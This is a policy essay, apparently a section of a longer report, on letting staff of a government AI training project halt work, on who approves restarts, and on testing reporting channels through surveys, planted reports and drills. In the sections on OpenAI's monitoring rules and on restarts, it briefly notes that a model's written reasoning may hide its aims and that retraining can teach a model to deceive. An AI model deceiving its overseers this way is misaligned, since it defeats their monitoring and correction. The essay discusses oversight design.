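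The August rules give some staff the power to halt a run. Automated tools are supposed to alert the company's safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must immediately pause the training run or evaluation, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported. This is a good rule because it requires the teams to pause when they are unsure. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that the tools scan a model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text, then pass possible problems to automated investigators.

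But the process starts with a machine's alert. An evaluator may be worried by a test result or learn that a manager has postponed a test, and a monitor of the model's behaviour is not looking for either problem. The teams also rely partly on the model's written reasoning, which does not always reflect what the model is trying to do, according to research noted by Fortune. A project should let staff start the same 30-minute clock by raising a concern.

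Under the August rules, an hour could pass between the first sign of trouble and the order to stop. McMillan closed the facility at Los Alamos within a day of Miller's call, after eight years of warnings.

OpenAI, a leading developer, paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after an incident. The pause weakens the argument that any halt would be ruinous, but it does not show that a junior employee could have stopped the work before the incident.

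### Who may restart, and on what evidence

On an offshore platform, the person with ultimate authority decides when work resumes. This is reasonable for a gas leak, since that person is on the platform and could also die in an explosion. The director of an AI training run does not face that danger and has a deadline to meet, so someone outside the training team should decide when to restart.

Los Alamos set the level of approval for each operation according to its risk. Its staff reviewed about 300 plutonium operations one at a time, and had to check that workers could follow each written procedure as it stood, that the signs and labels matched the safety limits, and that the people handling the material had taken refresher training. McMillan or a senior manager decided when each operation could resume, and in November 2013 McMillan delegated the decision for some operations that used small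 amounts of plutonium. The 2014 status list that the NNSA sent to the DNFSB shows that operations that had already resumed went through the director's process. Others, such as welding and assembly, needed a formal assessment by the contractor, and riskier chemical processing needed one by federal officials. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Review of the Plutonium Facility Restart of Fissile Material Operations* (2016) describes two of the federal assessments, which took place in 2015 while a separate office of the department checked the improvements.

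Director McMillan's role in this was a weakness. He had been reluctant to stop work, and in May 2014 the chairman of the nuclear safety board warned that McMillan was trying to restart high-risk work without first setting proper safety benchmarks.

An AI project could use similar levels without giving the final decision to its director:

| Length of halt | Who may end it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
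| Up to an hour | The duty officer, if the person who called the halt agrees | A specific explanation of the alarm |
| Up to a day | The compliance and risk-monitoring teams together | The original logs and, where possible, a repeat of the test |
| More than a day | The board | A written safety case that covers the cause, any missing tests and what the project will do if the problem returns |

The evidence for restarting work must explain why the alarm was raised, not just show that it has stopped. Hastings-Woodhouse warned that hasty attempts to correct a model's bad behaviour can reinforce it, for example by teaching the model to deceive. If engineers retrain a model until it no longer triggers a test, they may have removed the danger or only the sign of it. The board should therefore ask for a test that the engineers did not use in the retraining. It could also let the project restart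 in steps, beginning with work in which the model has no access to outside tools.

The law must protect the person who calls a halt. The model clause for a classified project protects anyone who gives information to an authorised recipient, but it doesn't cover someone who stops a training run. It needs another paragraph: "Nobody may take an adverse action against a person for halting work that she reasonably believed to be dangerous, or for refusing to restart it without the required approval." The second half protects the duty officer, whom a director might press to resume early. Someone who knowingly invents a danger would get no protection.

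With these rules, the evaluator could have called the duty officer on the evening of Tuesday, March 2, 2027. Within the hour, she would have sent the compliance team a page stating that the model had crossed a written threshold and that nobody had scheduled the follow-up test before Thursday's review. The team could then have confirmed from the rules and the test calendar that a required test was missing, and taken the case to the board.

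If the test began on Wednesday, it would end on Sunday, March 7, and the board could decide on Monday, after a halt of about six days. If missing a real danger would set the project back only two weeks, a six-day halt is worthwhile only if the alarm has at least a 43 percent chance of being real. If it would set the project back a year, a 2 percent chance is enough. On Tuesday night the evaluator could not have told the board how likely the danger was or how much time the project would lose by missing it, but by Monday the board would have had the test result.

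## Checking whether the protections work

An evaluator can halt work at night only if a duty officer answers the telephone and she believes that calling will not end her career. A project can promise both in its rules without providing either. If a year passes without a halt or an objection, the director can tell Congress that the staff have no concerns, but nobody can know from that record alone whether this is true.

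### What a quiet year can mean

When the media company 21st Century Fox faced claims that it had ignored a television host's misconduct, it answered that no employee had ever complained through its anonymous hotline. Soltes (2018) noted in *The Difficulty of Being Good* that people familiar with the company's practices recalled no discussion of a hotline, though the company insisted it had one.

A larger number of reports can be a good sign. Amy Edmondson's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) compared eight hospital nursing units and found more recorded drug errors in the better-led ones, apparently because nurses there were more willing to admit mistakes. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020) examined more than a million internal reports at American companies. It found that companies whose staff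 used the systems more had about 7 percent fewer lawsuits pending over the next three years and paid about 20 percent less in settlements. Good management may explain both the higher number of reports and the better legal results, but the finding is still a reason to distrust a low count.

To estimate what share of problems staff report, outside reviewers could search a random sample of test logs each quarter for skipped tests and results above a threshold, then check how many of these staff had already raised. Suppose staff raised four problems at each of two projects. If the reviewers find five problems at one project and forty at the other, including the four already raised at each, then staff reported most of the problems found at the first but only a tenth of those at the second. This check misses problems that don't appear in logs, such as pressure from a manager.

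### Following objections to the end

Average response times can mislead because they usually cover only closed cases. Such an average would have left out the 2025 complaint against the Director of National Intelligence for more than eight months. A project should therefore report both the share of objections it answered on time and the age of the oldest one still open.

A prompt acknowledgement does not prove that anyone investigated. Soltes quoted a manager at the security company ADT, whose hotline received more than 100 fraud allegations a year. Before 2014 nobody investigated them adequately. More than seven calls, going back two years, could have exposed one scheme early, but the company failed to investigate them and lost more than $100,000 as a result. The manager thought properly investigating the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000.

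There is no correct share of objections that should change a decision, and setting a target would be a mistake because managers could meet it by accepting trivial objections. But if twenty objections in a row change nothing, not even by adding a test, the staff may be making poor objections or the managers may have stopped listening. To help tell which, reviewers could read a sample of the objections without knowing the outcomes and say which ones they would have upheld.

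Employees who are afraid to object care most about what later happens to objectors, which takes the longest to measure. Two years after each objection, reviewers should compare the objector's pay, promotions, clearance and access to compartmented information with those of colleagues who had similar jobs and appraisals beforehand. They should also compare departures. If 20 percent of such colleagues leave within two years, two departures among ten objectors would be normal, but five or more would happen by chance only about 3 percent of the time. The reviewers should keep the objectors' names themselves, since a list in the personnel office could make reprisals easier.

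### Planted reports

An outsider can also test a reporting channel by using it. Soltes (2020), in *Paper Versus Practice*, sent nearly 250 companies four invented inquiries each, about accounting manipulation, bribery, harassment and discrimination. Each inquiry asked for guidance, to see whether anyone would give a useful answer. One company in five had an obstacle such as a disconnected telephone line or a web link to the wrong page, and about 10 percent did not answer in time. An earlier version of the study also found that 13 percent explicitly discouraged anonymity, and that companies with more regulatory violations were more likely to do so.

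Most of the companies responded, so the study does not support the view that hotlines are just for show. The failures still matter, because people tend to try internal channels first. Soltes cited a Securities and Exchange Commission figure that 83 percent of people who reported to the agency's hotline had already raised the matter inside their company.

A handful of successful tests would prove little. If a channel loses one report in ten, it still has a 35 percent chance of handling ten test reports without a failure. It takes 29 successes in a row to be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below 10 percent:

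0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

In a classified project, the outside reviewers should write the test reports and leave a sealed list of them with the inspector general. They should disclose that a report was a test as soon as they have an answer, so that investigators do not chase an invented danger or dismiss a real one as a test. Test reports cannot show whether managers retaliate, because the person who supposedly made the report does not exist.

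### Whether protection makes people speak

Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 85 percent of them had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. They feared being punished, damaging relationships and being seen as troublemakers, and some thought that speaking would achieve nothing. A law against reprisal addresses only the fear of punishment. Answering concerns promptly and visibly is a better remedy for the belief that objecting is pointless.

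Financial rewards appear to encourage employees to report fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41 percent of the cases in health care, where people who reveal fraud against the government can often claim part of the money it recovers. They exposed 14 percent in industries without such rewards. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap. Of the employees whose names became public, 82 percent said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly.

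*The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021), by Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos, separates cause from coincidence with a stronger design, using changes in unemployment benefits that American states make at different times. When a state raised its benefits, employees filed more complaints about workplace safety with the federal regulator. The higher benefits reduced the financial loss from being fired, though they did not forbid retaliation.

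Protecting whistleblowers can also increase false reports. In *Whistleblower Protection* (2020), Lydia Mechtenberg, Gerd Muehlheusser and Andreas Roider had laboratory participants play employees, employers and prosecutors. When employees could get protection by claiming to believe that their employer had done wrong, both true and false reports increased, and prosecutors became less willing to investigate. Requiring factual evidence for protection reduced the problem.

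None of these studies covered classified work. Rewards would work poorly there, because a safety warning rarely recovers any money and a bonus for finding danger would encourage false alarms. The finding on unemployment benefits is more useful. If the government suspends an objector's clearance, the project could require the contractor to keep paying them until someone outside the project has reviewed the suspension.

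The laboratory result raises a concern about the model clause, which requires only a reasonable belief. But the most useful items in the clause already concern easily verified facts, such as a missing test.

### Fear of reprisal in the federal workforce

For two decades the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) surveyed federal staff, asking among other things whether they could disclose a suspected breach of law without fear of reprisal. In 2024 it received 674,207 responses, a 41 percent response rate (NIH, *2024 Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey (FEVS) Report*, 2024). Across the government, 71.9 percent said they could (*Federal workforce unhappy, disengaged, new survey finds*, 2026). Results varied between agencies. At USAGM, the agency responsible for Voice of America, 61 percent agreed and 23 percent disagreed (USAGM, 2024).

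OPM cancelled the 2025 survey, so the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service ran its own that November and December. Only 22.5 percent of its 11,083 respondents were confident that they could report a violation without retribution. Scott Kupor, OPM's director, objected that the respondents made up about 0.5 percent of the workforce, according to FedManager's *Federal Workforce Morale Tumbles in New Survey as OPM Questions Data*. The problem is that the respondents chose to take part, not that there were too few of them, since a random sample of 11,083 would be accurate to within about one percentage point. The Partnership itself warned against direct comparison with earlier years.

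A rough calculation shows how strong that bias would have to be. If nothing had changed since 2024, staff who lacked confidence would have to be about nine times as likely to respond as those who had it:

(77.5 ÷ 22.5) ÷ (28.1 ÷ 71.9) ≈ 8.8

Unhappy staff may well have been more willing to answer, and the two surveys used different methods. But these problems seem unlikely to explain all of a ninefold difference, so confidence probably fell, though nobody knows by how much.

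Wagner (2026) reported in November, in *OPM formally ends FEVS in favor of agency-specific surveys*, that OPM had ended the governmentwide survey and told agencies to run their own. OPM's *Employee Survey Playbook* (2026) keeps the question on reprisal as one of ten required questions. Federal News Network's *OPM seeks to decentralize, revise governmentwide federal employee survey* (2026) reported that OPM's July proposal dropped a question on whether staff believed the results would be used, and would let an agency head withhold results on national security grounds. A classified project could therefore ask its staff about reprisal and keep the results secret.

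Staff may also be less candid when their employer holds their survey answers. In Partnership for Public Service's *OPM Dismantles Centralized Federal Employee Survey, Abandoning Workplace Accountability and Transparency* (2026), Cameron Kober and Bryon Casebolt argued that OPM had acted as a neutral third party, and that leaders could now more easily try to identify individual responses. An AI project should have its outside reviewers run the survey and send the results to Congress. Staff could draw unmarked, single-use codes, which would prevent duplicate answers without recording names. Reviewers should not publish separate figures for very small teams, where a manager could guess who had answered.

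The standard question also covers only breaches of law. The project should ask whether staff could report a danger that breaks no rule, and whether they could halt work without harming their careers.

### Drills for a warning and a halt

Unlike a survey of what people expect, a drill measures what actually happens. The State Department drills its embassies in sending CRITIC messages, brief warnings that must reach the highest levels of government as fast as possible and take priority over all other traffic. The system dates from the late 1950s. In its first year, it cut the time it took for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one, according to a declassified CIA report that Hastings-Woodhouse cited.

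The State Department's *Handling Symbols* (2005) called for one exercise a year at each post. Washington notified the post's management officer, who told the duty officer to prepare a short text. The communications staff put it into a ready-made template and sent it. Washington was supposed to acknowledge the message within ten minutes of the duty officer's receiving the text. The management officer then reported the results in writing.

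Hastings-Woodhouse suggested a similar system and drills for dangerous AI capabilities, with the NSA delivering each warning to the president and the project's teams at once. Contractors would need the authority to write such warnings. If the NSA also ran the project, another agency should deliver the warnings so that the NSA could not delay one about its own work.

An acknowledgement within ten minutes proves only that the message arrived. A drill for a halt order should go on until the training run has stopped, and then test whether it stays stopped:

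| Time limit | Who acts | What must happen |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Outside reviewer | Gives a randomly chosen technical worker a card describing an alarm |
| 3 minutes | Worker | Reaches the duty officer and calls a halt |
| 10 minutes | Duty officer and operators | Stop the run, save the model and logs, cut the model's access to other systems and confirm this to the worker |
| 60 minutes | Worker and compliance team | She sends a written justification, and the team acknowledges it |
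| 90 minutes | Manager playing a part | Demands a restart, which the duty officer refuses without a signed decision |

The project should rehearse on a small model first, then hold the drill four times a year on its main run, including at night and with the first duty officer absent. Four stops of 90 minutes would take six hours, or 0.07 percent of the year, plus the time to restart. The drill plans should stay off any system that the model can read, and staff need an agreed phrase to signal a real alarm during a drill.

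State's exercise messages contain the word "exercise", which prevents panic but also shows that the danger is not real. One halt drill a year should therefore be unlabeled, and only the reviewers and a safety observer should know it is a drill. Even then, the worker with the card takes no personal risk by calling, so drills cannot replace the survey or the comparison of careers.

Someone must also check that the drills take place. GAO's *Embassy Evacuations* examined how many overseas posts reported completing each of nine types of required annual drill. An AI project's outside reviewers should attend the drills instead of relying on the project's own reports of them.

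### Ten tests before the project starts

The outside reviewers and the inspector general should apply the following tests together and send the results to Congress. An arrangement marked "Director" is one that a project director, given the necessary authority by the head of the agency, could adopt alone and later revoke. An arrangement marked "Congress" needs legislation to be secure.

| Test | Pass mark | Evidence | Who can adopt it |
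|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Protection from reprisal | Everyone with access can bring a claim in federal court | The statute, and an outside lawyer's opinion on each type of post | Congress |
| 2. Secrecy agreements | All state the right to report; 27 of 30 randomly chosen staff can name two authorised recipients | Signed agreements; interviews by reviewers | Director |
| 3. Technical objections | In ten trials, the panel always decides within a day whether the rules require a test | Time-stamped objections and answers | Director |
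| 4. Route to Congress | A trial complaint reaches cleared committee staff within 48 hours, without managers' help | The committee's acknowledgement | Congress |
| 5. Public warnings | A reviewer clears, redacts or refuses five sample pages within five working days | The pages and written reasons | Director |
| 6. Outside review | The board has a quorum and deputies; its staff can open 20 randomly chosen logs without asking | Appointment records; a live demonstration | Congress |
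| 7. Reporting channels | 29 planted reports in a row receive a proper answer on time | The reviewers' sealed list and the answers | Director |
| 8. Halts | Three drills in a row, one at night, stop the run within ten minutes and preserve the logs | Observers' notes and system records | Director |
| 9. Restarts | Nobody can resume a long halt without the board's signature, even on the director's order | The statute, and a drill in which the director tries | Congress |
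| 10. Staff confidence | 80 percent answer the survey; 75 percent of them say they could report a danger safely | Results held by reviewers | Director |

The pass marks are judgement calls. The 75 percent in the last test is slightly above the government's 2024 average on a similar question, and a project working on more dangerous technology should arguably aim higher. The project should have to pass all ten tests, because a good hotline does not make up for a halt order that fails at night. It should repeat the tests every year, when there will also be real objections to examine, along with the careers of the people who raised them.

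A director could set up six of the ten protections within months, and a cautious one should do so without waiting for Congress. But the same director could abolish them in an afternoon, most likely when an objection threatened a deadline. Putting them in a contract or regulation would make abolishing them slower, though not impossible. In February, OPM (2026) used a regulation to hand enforcement of the reprisal rules for Schedule Policy/Career staff to their own agencies. Until Congress acts, the director should at least promise to give it 30 days' notice before weakening any of the six.

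### Scoring the evaluator's case

Comparing the evaluator's case under a weak and a strong set of arrangements shows how much they could change the outcome. Under the weak set, she works on an NSA contract with today's legal protections, an objection process copied from the nuclear regulator and a review board without a quorum. Under the strong set, the project has passed all ten tests. An arrangement scores two points if, by Thursday, March 4, 2027, it can hold up the next phase of training, one if it guarantees only a later answer, and none if it guarantees nothing. Protection from reprisal scores two for a full remedy from a court, one for a partial remedy and none for a recommendation.

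| Arrangement | Weak set | Points | Strong set | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection from reprisal | A panel may advise the agency, if an inspector general convenes one | 0 | A court can award damages but not restore her clearance | 1 |
| Technical objection | She can file only after the decision; answer between March 22 and April 5 | 1 | The panel advises on Wednesday, and the next phase waits for the test | 2 |
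| Route to Congress | If the inspector general can't assess her result, no deadline applies | 0 | The committees receive her complaint on Friday | 1 |
| Public warning | Answer by April 16, perhaps with both facts removed | 1 | Answer within five working days | 1 |
| Outside review | The board's staff ask questions, which the project may ignore | 0 | A reviewer reads the logs on Wednesday, and approval cannot take effect without an answer | 2 |
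| Halt | She can refuse only her own work | 0 | The run stops on Tuesday night | 2 |
| Total | | 2 of 12 | | 9 of 12 |

Three of the channels in the strong set can delay Thursday's decision. None in the weak set can, even though it has an official channel for nearly every kind of concern.

Suppose that on Wednesday morning the director revokes every protection a director controls, including the objection panel, the fast review of public statements and the staff's power to call a halt. The strong score drops from nine to four, but the outside reviewers can still read the logs and hold up Thursday's approval until the director answers them.
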